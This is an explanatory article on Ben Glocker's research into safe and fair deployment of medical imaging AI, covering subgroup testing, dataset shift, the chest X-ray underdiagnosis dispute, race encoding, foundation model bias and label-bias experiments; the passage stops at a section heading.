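# Ben Glocker's views on safe and fair clinical deployment of medical AI

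## Who Ben Glocker is and how medical imaging AI is tested

Ben Glocker is a computer scientist and Professor in Machine Learning for Imaging at Imperial College London. He builds and studies software that reads medical scans, and much of his recent work concerns how a hospital can know that such software is safe for its own patients and stays safe after installation. To build software with machine learning, developers collect thousands of past scans with their diagnoses, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those diagnoses. The developers don't write rules for spotting a tumour or a lung infection. The resulting model may work well in the hospital that supplied the scans but badly in another, or well on average but badly for one ethnic group. Researchers disagree about how to measure such failures, what causes them and what a hospital should demand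 before it uses a product, and Glocker has taken positions on all three questions.

### Posts and commercial ties

Glocker earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich, worked at Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, and joined Imperial College London as a lecturer in 2013. He became a professor there in 2022, according to the university's *Brief Bio*, an older version of his CV. He co-leads Imperial's Biomedical Image Analysis Group.

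His research chair in the "Safe Deployment of Medical Imaging AI" is named after the Royal Academy of Engineering, a British body that funds engineering research, and Kheiron Medical, a London company that made software for breast cancer screening. The Academy's *Research Chairs and Senior Research Fellowships 2022-23* describes its aim as developing safeguards for medical imaging AI, including automatic failure detection, performance monitoring and bias analysis. Glocker is also Knowledge Transfer Lead, a role concerned with getting research into use outside universities, at the CHAI Hub, a British research network on causality in healthcare AI whose director is at the University of Edinburgh. His current Imperial College London staff page, *Professor Ben Glocker*, lists him as a former member of the UK National Screening Committee's AI Task Group, which advised the government on the use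 of AI in screening programmes.

He has worked with companies for much of his time at Imperial. In 2016 he spoke at a deep learning summit, where he met Peter Kecskemethy and Tobias Rijken, who founded Kheiron that year. He became an adviser to the firm. Kheiron's *Dr. Ben Glocker, One of the World's Top Researchers in Machine Learning* (2021) announced on 30 November 2021 that he was joining as Head of Machine Learning Research while on sabbatical from the university. Explaining the move, Glocker said that academics "sometimes struggle to move these ideas beyond the writing of scientific papers", and that somebody has to build the products if the ideas are to affect patient care. Kheiron added that he would help make sure its algorithms worked for patients regardless of their ethnic background or where they lived.

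DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the American imaging provider RadNet, has since bought Kheiron. Axente (2024) announced the purchase on 22 October 2024 in *Deephealth Expands Its AI-Powered Cancer Diagnostic and Screening Portfolio*, and the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. Glocker's current staff page no longer lists a job at Kheiron, although his older CV does. The June 2025 version of *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, lists him as a part-time employee of DeepHealth. He has also advised HeartFlow, a heart diagnostics company, since 2018, and he leads a joint HeartFlow and Imperial research team.

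Glocker's own employers would have to pay for the more thorough testing he asks for. But a vendor with large archives of scans can afford such tests more easily than a small competitor can, and may gain from a rule that every vendor must run them. Glocker has also co-authored evaluations of the breast screening product that DeepHealth now sells.

### From a scan to a decision

Most of the models in this debate are classifiers, which sort images into classes such as "signs of pneumonia" and "no signs of pneumonia". A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. The model passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic, which turn it into a shorter list of numbers (the model's internal features) and finally into a single score, often between 0 and 1. A higher score means the scan looks more like the diseased scans in the training data. A score of 0.7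 can be read as "seven in ten such patients are ill" only if the developers have calibrated the model, which means checking its scores against real outcomes and correcting them.

Somebody must then choose a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as a positive finding. In breast screening, a positive finding means the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. The former Kheiron product takes four mammogram images and recommends whether to recall the woman. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) fixed the product's thresholds before running it on any of their study data. This order matters because a researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the right answers can choose the one that makes the product look best.

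Researchers test a classifier on scans that were not used to train it, from patients whose true condition doctors have established by other means. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient raises both figures, so the right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to call a patient back unnecessarily.

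Since each threshold gives a different pair of figures, researchers often report a measure that covers all thresholds. They plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the resulting curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

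AUROC measures only ranking, which matters when researchers compare groups of patients. Suppose a model scores every patient in one group 0.1 lower than similar patients in another group. The order of patients within each group stays the same, and so does each group's AUROC. But with one threshold for everyone, the model will miss more of the sick patients in the lower-scoring group.

Prevalence, the share of a group that has the disease, affects how likely a positive finding is to be correct. A hypothetical model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 people of whom 1% are ill, it flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only about 15% of the people it flags have the disease. This percentage is the positive predictive value. If 10% of the 10,000 are ill, the same model flags 900 sick people and 450 healthy ones, and the positive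 predictive value rises to 67%.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between subgroups, which are sets of patients who share a characteristic such as sex, age, ethnicity or the scanner used. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 200 patients with the disease in group A and 100 in group B, and the model misses 20 in each group. It has flagged 180 of 200 sick patients in A, a sensitivity of 90%, and 80 of 100 in B, a sensitivity of 80%. A sick patient in group B is therefore twice as likely to be missed. Neither the number of missed patients in each group nor the combined sensitivity of 87% (260 of 300) shows this difference.

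The gap of ten percentage points is a simple fairness metric, a number that compares a model's behaviour across subgroups. The gap is uncertain because there are so few patients, and a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 1 to 19 points. It also doesn't identify the cause. The patients in group B may have had an earlier and fainter stage of the disease, their scans may have come from an older machine, or their doctors may have recorded the diagnoses less accurately. Each of these causes would call for a different response.

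Narrowing the uncertainty takes many patients, particularly in screening, where few of the people scanned have cancer. Oberije and colleagues therefore defend retrospective studies, which run a model on archives of old scans. They judge that prospective studies, which follow the model in live use, are usually too small to analyse subgroups properly. However, a retrospective study cannot show whether the model would have led doctors to cancers that nobody followed up at the time.

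### When the hospital differs from the test

All of these figures describe a model's performance on one set of data. Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Roschewitz and colleagues distinguish two main forms. In a prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common, as it may over time or between regions, which changes the positive predictive value as shown above. In a covariate shift, the images themselves change, perhaps because the patients are different. If they change because the hospital has bought a new scanner or takes images differently, the covariate shift is called an acquisition shift.

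Engineers can often correct for a prevalence shift by rescaling the model's outputs, without retraining it. But if the real cause is a new scanner, rescaling may make the errors worse. Both kinds of shift can change the scores in similar ways, so a hospital whose rate of positive findings rises cannot tell from that alone whether more of its patients are ill.

Shortcut learning is a different fault, which a shift often exposes. A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that is correlated with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. For example, a hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model trained there could get good results by detecting traces of the portable machine in the image. Testing it on more scans from the same hospital would not reveal the fault, because the sickest patients in the test set were also X-rayed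 in bed. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the model would flag healthy people.

### How his concerns moved

Glocker's talks show roughly when each of these problems became prominent in his work. *Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Shooter, 2020), posted in August 2020, gives the abstract of a talk in which Glocker said that machines able to read scans with "super-human performance" were within reach. He saw the difficulty as getting them from the laboratory into the clinic, and asked, "How do we know when the machine gets it wrong?" He also asked whether researchers could predict failures and make a model robust to changes in clinical data. The talk may be older than the posting, since his CV lists talks with very similar titles at healthcare summits in 2017 and 2018. The abstract does not mention differences between groups of patients.

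Glocker was already speaking and writing regularly about causality by then. He gave talks called "Causality Matters in Medical Imaging" in January and February 2020, and in July he and two colleagues published a paper with the same title.

Glocker brought the two lines together in the abstract of a June 2021 seminar, *Towards Safer AI in Medical Imaging* (Glocker, 2021). He described work on "dataset mismatch between the development and deployment stage", another name for dataset shift. He listed automatic quality control, failure detection and uncertainty estimation (a measure of how far to trust each output) as safeguards needed for safe clinical use. He also proposed using causal reasoning to find possible biases while a model is being designed. This means asking how the data came about, for instance who was scanned and on which machine, before anyone trains a model on them. Finally, he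 suggested that counterfactual images could help to explain a model's predictions. These are artificial scans that show how a patient's image might have looked if one thing about the patient or the scanner had been different.

Bias appears in that abstract only in general terms. Patient groups first appear in his titles in March 2022, with a seminar on the "algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics". British law forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex and age. A model encodes them when its internal features contain information about them, whether or not its predictions use that information. In September 2022 he spoke in Singapore on bias in models that detect disease in chest X-rays, and that year he also helped to organise a workshop on fairness in medical imaging.

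Glocker continued to work on safety after he took up the study of bias. He gave three talks on "safety nets" in 2022, and in June 2023 he spoke at the Royal Society in London on "safe deployment", the phrase in the title of his chair. The chair's programme includes the analysis of bias alongside failure detection and monitoring. Under that plan, unequal performance across groups is another kind of failure for a hospital to catch, and is as much a matter of safety engineering as of ethics.

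### What he has said himself and what he has co-signed

The public record of Glocker's views is large and uneven. Imperial College London's *Media*, a list of his press appearances, runs from 2013 to February 2026 and includes the Financial Times, New Scientist and BBC radio. It also lists an opinion piece on fairness for the health news site STAT, published the day Kheiron announced his appointment. Imperial's *Talks* lists recorded lectures, including keynotes at research conferences in 2021 and 2023 and a talk at a 2025 conference of the Royal College of Radiologists and the NHS. He has also given podcast interviews, including one for BioPOD's *AI in healthcare*, a series by doctoral students in Edinburgh.

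Glocker's detailed arguments are in scientific papers written with co-authors. Imperial College London's page for his research chair lists 25 publications from 2023 to 2025, none of which he wrote alone. He is the last author on 20 of them, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher who supervised the project. As an author, he takes responsibility for a paper's claims, but he may not have chosen the wording or drawn the same policy conclusions as every co-author. His group's experimental results are even weaker evidence of his personal opinions, because a finding that a model treats two groups differently does not determine what a hospital should do about it.

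Glocker spoke only for himself when Stokel-Walker interviewed him for *The science machines come of age*, published in Imperial's magazine in February 2026. He said that a system trained on skewed healthcare data "exacerbates biases that you have in your data". One of his laboratory's responses is to generate realistic synthetic images for populations with too few real ones. He wanted hospitals to introduce AI "at a sensible pace" and to use it alongside human readers, not in their place. As evidence of what AI can do, he cited a British breast screening trial in which it flagged several cancers that human experts had missed. Stokel-Walker does not name the trial or the product, or mention Glocker's work for companies that sell breast screening software.

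## Subgroup testing and shortcut learning

Glocker and his co-authors want developers to test a model separately on each subgroup of patients. They also warn that finding a gap between subgroups, like the one between groups A and B above, does not show what caused it. Both points come up in a dispute in *Nature Medicine* over whether AI overlooks disease in historically underserved patients.

### The underdiagnosis dispute

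In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on each of three public American chest X-ray collections and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Software had extracted the image labels from radiologists' written reports. An image counted as "no finding" if it had none of the listed disease labels. The team measured each model's underdiagnosis rate, the share of X-rays with a disease label that the model classified as "no finding". This rate equals 100% minus the model's sensitivity to disease of any kind.

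Only MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, recorded race and insurance. Its underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. In one of the other collections, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, although it included very few people over 80.

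In most of the data, the groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Random errors would have raised both, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively biased towards classifying these patients as healthy. Doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups, and the team suspected that the models had learned this bias from the labels and amplified it, missing even patients whom doctors had diagnosed correctly.

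Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not separate a biased model from biased data, though they did not claim that the models were fair. They pointed first to differences in prevalence between age groups. In CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model trained on such data may give younger patients higher "no finding" scores. With one decision threshold for all patients, it will then label more young people "no finding", whether they are healthy or sick, so it will miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in this group. The original study had taken this pattern as a sign of selective bias. Developers can correct for it by rebalancing the data or adjusting the thresholds.

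Wrong labels are harder to deal with. Suppose doctors overlook disease in 20 of every 100 sick patients in one group and record those 20 as healthy. A model that had learned to repeat the oversight would agree with the faulty labels, and the test would show no gap. A better model that spotted the disease in all 100 would disagree with 20 labels, and the test would record 20 errors. Bernhardt and colleagues also saw a contradiction in the original argument. Because the test images were a random sample of the same collection as the training images, the argument required the labels to be accurate enough to prove bias in the test but wrong enough to have caused it in training.

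The example shows that faulty labels can hide or create a gap, but it doesn't explain the gap that Seyyed-Kalantari's team found. The better model would seem to give too many false alarms in the neglected group, but the team found too few. Their result fits a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes on new patients, but it also fits a difference in age and prevalence between the groups.

In a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that other differences between the groups might explain the gaps. Seyyed-Kalantari's team replied to both critiques in the same journal that year. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that the labels might carry doctors' bias and that prevalence differed between groups. They still wanted equal underdiagnosis rates, because a sick patient whom the model clears is at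 a disadvantage whatever the reason. They also doubted that hospitals could solve the problem with a separate threshold for each group, because small groups give unreliable thresholds, combining characteristics multiplies the number of thresholds, and people do not always describe their race consistently.

Both sides therefore accept that these models missed more disease in some groups at a shared threshold, and neither fully trusts the labels. They disagree about whether this difference is evidence of bias in the models. Settling this would take X-rays with independently confirmed diagnoses, rather than more analysis of the same labels. Other researchers have still often adopted the original reading. For example, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) cites it as an established result.

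### Recognising race and using it

A model could treat racial groups differently only if it could tell them apart. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that models can learn to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists generally assumed that X-rays did not show race. On data from hospitals that had not supplied the training images, the models reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

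The team could not find out how the models predicted race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing, and disease labels gave at most 0.61. The models could usually predict race from a ninth of the image, and some information about race remained even when the researchers shrank the X-ray to four pixels by four. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that the ability to predict race was not in itself the important issue, but that it "creates an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging".

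Through shortcut learning, a model might raise or lower a patient's score because of race instead of signs of illness. This could happen if one racial group had more of a disease in the training data, or if doctors recorded the disease more often in that group. In the abstract of a talk for the University of Copenhagen's *Responsible AI Seminar*, Glocker wrote that a model may pick up undesirable correlations between racial identity and clinical outcome, and that such correlations are often present in historical data.

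Glocker and his co-authors disagree with a common way of testing whether disease detection models use race. Gichoya's team froze the internal features of a model trained to detect disease, then trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The new layer succeeded, and the team concluded that disease models were at risk of using race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argued that this test can show that a model's features encode race, but not whether the model uses that information to detect disease.

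Suppose, for example, that a model classifies pictures of coloured shapes by colour, and computes two numbers for each picture. The sum of the numbers distinguishes blue from orange, and the difference between them distinguishes crosses from circles. A researcher can use the two numbers to train a new layer that identifies shapes perfectly. The original model still does not use shape, because it only adds the numbers. In a disease model, the final layer likewise determines which combinations of features affect the score, and the test discards that layer.

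Glocker and colleagues then ran the test on networks that could not have learned about race. On CheXpert, a disease model trained on all patients gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80 for predicting race. A network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and even one with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. A positive result is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race.

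### How Glocker's group looked for use

The same 2023 study proposed combining three methods. It used 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, and compared White, Asian and Black patients. The group trained a standard network to detect 14 conditions and analysed two labels, "no finding" and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They set each threshold to give a 20% false positive rate across all patients. For "no finding", a false positive is a sick patient whom the model labels "no finding".

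At first the group found the same kind of gap as Seyyed-Kalantari's team. On MIMIC-CXR the model cleared 25% of the X-rays of sick Black patients and 19% of those of sick White patients. It also correctly cleared more of the healthy Black patients, 80% against 75%. The AUROC was 0.85 for both groups, so the model ranked patients equally well in each, but the shared threshold led to more missed disease and fewer false alarms among Black patients. The group then swapped the models, testing the one trained at Stanford on the MIMIC-CXR images, and got the same 25% and 19%. They took this as a sign that the make-up of the test set was producing the gap. That is plausible, but software had labelled both the Stanford and MIMIC-CXR images from radiology reports, so a labelling bias common to the two would also persist after the swap.

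In test-set resampling, the first of the three methods, the researchers drew X-rays repeatedly from the original test images until the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and prevalence. For "no finding", the gap on CheXpert disappeared and the rate for Black patients on MIMIC-CXR fell from 25% to 21%.

For pleural effusion, the sensitivity gap remained. On the resampled CheXpert images, sensitivity was 72% for Black patients, 78% for White patients and 80% for Asian patients. AUROC was also slightly lower for Black patients, so a different threshold would not have fully solved the problem. The sensitivity gap also persisted on MIMIC-CXR, but there the AUROC for Black patients was as high as for any other group.

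Resampling helps to find a cause, but it does not show that patients are safe, because a hospital treats the people who actually come in. If its Black patients are younger and the model misses disease in too many young people, more of its sick Black patients will go home undiagnosed. Resampling also does not correct wrong labels, as the group acknowledged.

The second method, multitask learning, trains one model to predict disease, sex and race together. If race helped to predict disease, training on race labels might improve the disease results, but they barely changed. Race was also harder to recover from the ordinary model's features than from the multitask model's, with an AUROC about 0.17 lower. The group cited this gap against the objection that the ordinary model had already learned to encode race and so had nothing to gain from the labels. If that were so, they argued, race would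 be equally easy to recover from both models.

The third method is to inspect the features, the 1,024 numbers the network uses to represent each X-ray. That is too many to plot, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the numbers vary most. In the ordinary model, the main direction separated sick patients from healthy ones, with no obvious separation by race or sex, though younger patients clustered towards "no finding". In the multitask model, the first direction mainly separated patients by sex, the second by disease, and the third and fourth by race. These directions are at right angles to each other, which suggests that the model did not rely on race or sex to detect disease.

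The group found no strong evidence that the disease models used race. They added that a visual check might miss weak links to race, and statistical tests did find some differences between racial groups in the models' final scores. The methods made the use of race a less likely explanation for the pleural effusion gap, but the cause is still unknown.

Other researchers have linked encoding more closely to unfairness. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang and colleagues used the frozen-feature test on X-ray, eye and skin models and concluded that encoding leads to fairness gaps. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown and colleagues proposed a more direct check, which measures whether a fairness metric rises and falls with the strength of the encoding. If it doesn't, encoding is a poor explanation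 for a fairness gap.

### The 2023 foundation model study

Glocker's group next examined a foundation model, which developers train on a large general dataset and then adapt to particular tasks. A hospital or company can build on one without having many scans of its own, but may know little about how it was trained. The model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) was proprietary, and its developers had trained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outsiders could send it images and get features back, but could not inspect or change it.

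The study used the same 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 patients. The group trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on the foundation model's features, using 76,205 of the images. They compared these classifiers with the ordinary network from the encoding study, which had been trained on the same 76,205 images. They kept 38,240 images for testing and resampled them to balance race, age and prevalence.

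The foundation model's features differed more between sexes and between races than the reference model's did. In the three main directions of variation, which mostly captured disease, 10 of 12 group comparisons were statistically significant, against 4 of 12 for the reference model. The classifiers built on the foundation model also performed consistently worse than the reference model.

The study's best-known figures compare each classifier's performance in a subgroup with its own average over all subgroups, not with the reference model. Performance was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for female patients on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion. These percentages are relative changes in Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. An 11% drop from an average J of 0.50, for example, would bring it to about 0.45, and would not mean that the model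 missed 11% more Black patients.

Glocker and colleagues concluded that the foundation model may be unsafe for clinical use. Their evidence supports a warning about this model on this dataset, but it doesn't show that foundation models are less fair in general. They studied only one and could not trace the origin of its bias. They also accepted that part of the difference might arise because they had adjusted every part of the reference model to Stanford's images but kept the foundation model's features fixed.

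Medical Xpress' *AI chest X-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias* (2023) quoted Glocker as saying, "Dataset size alone does not guarantee a better or fairer model." He called for careful data collection to make datasets diverse and representative, and wanted foundation models used in clinical decisions to be "fully accessible and transparent". He also rejected the idea that AI is simply a black box, saying, "We can open the box and inspect the features." He described this as one way to monitor a model continuously and flag problems that need a second look.

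### What the 2026 papers add

These results are three years old and concern older models. Two papers first posted in August 2026 address the same questions in newer models. The first, from Glocker's group, is *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. In it, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a publicly available foundation model, to eight diagnostic labels in MIMIC-CXR. Glocker is the last author and was still working part-time for DeepHealth.

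The most elaborate method combined features from several layers of Rad-DINO and gave the best results on every label. For pneumonia, the AUROC rose from 0.79 with the simplest method to 0.86. This method also encoded race most strongly, but the gaps between subgroups did not consistently grow or shrink. Among versions that used different layers, the one with only early layers encoded race most weakly but had some of the largest gaps. In 2023 the group had treated a foundation model's strong encoding of race and sex as a reason for concern. Gupta and colleagues now conclude that developers cannot infer fairness from encoding or overall accuracy and have to measure it for each task.

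However, they measured it by AUROC alone, which cannot detect a gap that arises at the threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues in Germany, who are not part of Glocker's group, found in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) that most racial gaps arise at the threshold. They combined nine public image models with 13 chest X-ray findings to make 117 classifiers, each with a single threshold for all patients.

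At each of the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 classifiers showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC, but the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of them at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease. A group with fewer false positives usually had more missed disease, so a low false positive rate did not mean better care. Training the underlying image models on racially balanced data did not remove the gaps.

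This extends what Glocker's group saw in one network in 2023 and supports the point in the *Nature Medicine* reply that a single threshold will treat different groups differently. It also makes age a less complete explanation, because when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age within the same hospital, 103 of the 117 classifiers still had a significant racial gap in false positives. Lotfinia and colleagues tested for specific diseases and did not equalise prevalence, so this doesn't contradict the 2023 resampling result for "no finding".

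They advise developers to examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test whether separate thresholds would work, and the objections Seyyed-Kalantari's team raised in 2021 still apply. They also did not prove that the AUROCs were equal, because in Boston their test would typically have missed a difference smaller than about 0.08. Gupta's study, which used X-rays from the same Boston hospital, has the same uncertainty, and some of the AUROC gaps it compared may be no larger than chance would produce.

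### What a subgroup report should contain

Glocker and his co-authors have explicitly asked for some of the items below. Others follow from the evidence, but he has not asked for them in these papers.

| What to report | Why it matters | Whose item |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each relevant subgroup, with an analysis of failures | An average can hide a badly served group | Glocker's, with co-authors (Glocker and colleagues) |
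| Results for each task the model performs | Gaps differ from one disease to the next | Glocker's, with co-authors (Gupta and colleagues) |
| Results after correcting for age and prevalence | Differences between patients can look like bias in the model | Glocker's, with co-authors (Glocker and colleagues) |
| The uncorrected results beside them | These describe the hospital's actual patients | Inferred |
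| AUROC, plus sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold in use | Equal ranking can go with unequal errors | Inferred from his group's practice and from Lotfinia and colleagues |
| Who or what made the diagnostic labels, and how accurate they are in each subgroup | Faulty labels can hide or create a gap | Inferred from Bernhardt and colleagues |
| Separate results for each hospital | Pooling can turn a difference between hospitals into one between races | Inferred from Lotfinia and colleagues |
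| The number of patients in each subgroup, and margins of error that allow for repeat scans | Several scans of one person are not independent evidence | Inferred from Lotfinia and colleagues |

The last two items can change a report's conclusion. When Lotfinia's team pooled patients across hospitals, 40 of the 117 classifiers showed a significant racial difference in AUROC that appeared in neither hospital alone. When the team shuffled race labels at random among patients and treated every image as independent, about half of their tests for a gap in false positives were significant by the usual standard, although no real gap existed.

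A hospital can produce such a report only if it records its patients' demographics. Of the six chest X-ray collections in Lotfinia's study, only the two from Boston and Stanford included patients' race. Glocker's group has called for diverse datasets with detailed demographic information because nobody can check a model for a gap between groups that the data do not identify.

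## Why he thinks fairness metrics are not enough

Glocker and his co-authors argue that a hospital cannot tell from a fairness metric alone whether a gap between subgroups is a fault or how to correct it, because the same gap can arise in several ways that call for different responses. They want developers to work out how the data came about first, and then choose the metric and the remedy accordingly.

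### Causal diagrams

*The Book of Why*, by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, prompted the group to take up causality in the summer of 2018, according to *Causality in predictive analytics*, a post about the resulting paper. That paper, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020), recommended drawing a causal diagram of each imaging task. The diagram has a point for each variable, such as the scan, the disease and the diagnosis recorded as the label. An arrow runs from one variable to another if forcing a change in the first would change how likely each value of the second is, with all else held constant. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption that the first variable has no direct effect on the second.

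In one of their examples, sunlight damages skin cells and also affects vitamin D levels. Vitamin D therefore helps predict skin damage, but taking supplements would not affect the damage. Statistics on the two variables alone would not show this.

For imaging, they ask whether the image causes the label or the disease causes the image. They test this by asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Altering a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result, so when the label comes from a biopsy, the disease causes the image. A dermatologist who labels the mole "suspicious" by looking at the photograph might label an altered one differently, so in that case the image causes the label.

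The causal direction between image and label affects what can go wrong in a new hospital. If the disease causes the image, the disease may be more common there or may look different in the body. If the image causes the label, the patients' anatomy may differ, or the annotators may follow different labelling rules. A change in those rules is harder to correct than a known change in prevalence, because developers may have to relabel scans.

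The direction also affects whether unlabelled scans are useful for training. A model trained on annotators' judgements learns to imitate the annotators, and unannotated scans carry no information about how annotators decide. Castro and colleagues called this conclusion "possibly controversial" and knew of no systematic test of it in medical imaging.

### Three ways in which groups can differ

Jones, Castro and colleagues applied this reasoning to fairness in *No Fair Lunch* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2024 with Glocker as last author. The article is about dataset bias, which a model would reproduce even if it fitted its training data perfectly.

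They divide the content of a scan into signs of the disease and signs of the patient's group, such as skin colour or the traces of one hospital's scanner. A dataset is unbiased if the signs of the group add nothing to the prediction once the signs of the disease are known:

P(label | disease signs, group signs) = P(label | disease signs)

Three kinds of difference between groups can break this condition, and each can be legitimate or unfair.

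| Difference | Legitimate example | Unfair example | Remedy if unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: the disease is more common in one group | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how common skin cancer appears in each racial group | Collect more data, rebalance the groups or remove group information from the model |
| Presentation: the same disease looks different | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease | Collect better data, since no general technical remedy is known |
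| Annotation: similar patients get different labels | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels X-rays less accurately from Spanish reports than from English ones | Relabel the data under one policy |

The scans and labels alone do not show whether a difference between groups is legitimate or unfair. If it is legitimate, Jones and colleagues recommend training the model as usual and letting it use the group information. Forcing a dementia model to ignore age, for example, would discard a real risk factor.

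Their framework has three steps:

1. Identify which of the three differences the dataset contains.
2. Decide whether each one is fair. Will it persist where the hospital uses the model? Is there a known biological cause? Would a medical ethicist accept the use of group information?
3. Choose metrics and remedies that keep the fair differences and counter the unfair ones.

On this view, the fairest model is the one that would perform best in a hospital without the unfair differences, even if no such hospital exists.

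### Two invented examples

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in two groups. Both fairness gaps are zero. The disease affects 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. The positive predictive value (PPV) is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

For the first group this gives 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. For the second it gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 0.50, so half of the flagged patients are healthy. To raise the second figure to 0.69 at the same sensitivity, the model would need a false positive rate of about 0.04 in that group, and the two groups' false positive rates would then differ. When prevalence differs between groups, no model that produces false positives can equalise sensitivity, false positive rate and the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

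The right choice depends on why prevalence differs. If the second group really is healthier, the lower predictive value reflects its lower risk. If its sick members could not get to a clinic, the 10% is misleading, and the predictive value will change once they can.

In the second example, doctors record 20 of every 100 sick patients in one group as healthy. A model that copies those labels perfectly has a sensitivity of 100% when developers test it against them, the same as in a correctly labelled group, but it detects only 80% of the patients who are actually sick. A larger test set with the same labelling error would not reveal the gap.

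### When harm leaves no gap

Faulty labels produce a visible gap only if the model can tell the groups apart. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured how well a classifier could predict a patient's group from an image. Across 11 combinations of dataset and characteristic, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

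When groups are easy to separate, a model can learn a different rule for each, so bad labels in one group mainly harm that group. When they are hard to separate, the model applies one blended rule to everyone. Any harm then affects all groups alike, so comparing them does not reveal it.

To test this, the researchers marked 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy in the training data. Accuracy did not fall significantly in either group when the AUROC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose accuracy while the other was mostly unaffected. The results support the prediction about visible gaps but did not show the evenly spread harm, perhaps because the wrong labels made up a small share of the data.

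Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, did produce such harm. Their models classified breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms as dense or non-dense. In one subgroup at a time, the team relabelled 30% of patients in the less dense of the two "dense" categories as non-dense. They set the decision threshold on a separate validation set, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%.

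One experiment used three random subgroups, which no model could tell apart, and only one of them had label errors. When the validation labels contained the same errors as the training labels, sensitivity fell from just over 0.91 to about 0.83 in all three subgroups, so a fairness metric would have shown almost no gap.

The team then grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly. Hologic machines had produced 89% of the images. With errors in the Hologic labels, sensitivity for Hologic images was 0.898 when the team set the threshold on correct labels and 0.518 when they set it on faulty ones. A dense image mislabelled as non-dense counts as a false alarm when the model flags it, so the threshold has to rise until these apparent false alarms drop to 10%, which makes the model miss many dense images.

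Errors in the labels of Fujifilm images, which made up under 3% of the images, reduced sensitivity for that subgroup from 0.923 to 0.750 even when the threshold was set on correct validation labels. Those correct labels did not protect the subgroup, because Hologic images largely determined the threshold. The team introduced all the errors artificially and assumed that the original labels were right, so the results show how much damage label bias can do, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

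### Removing group information

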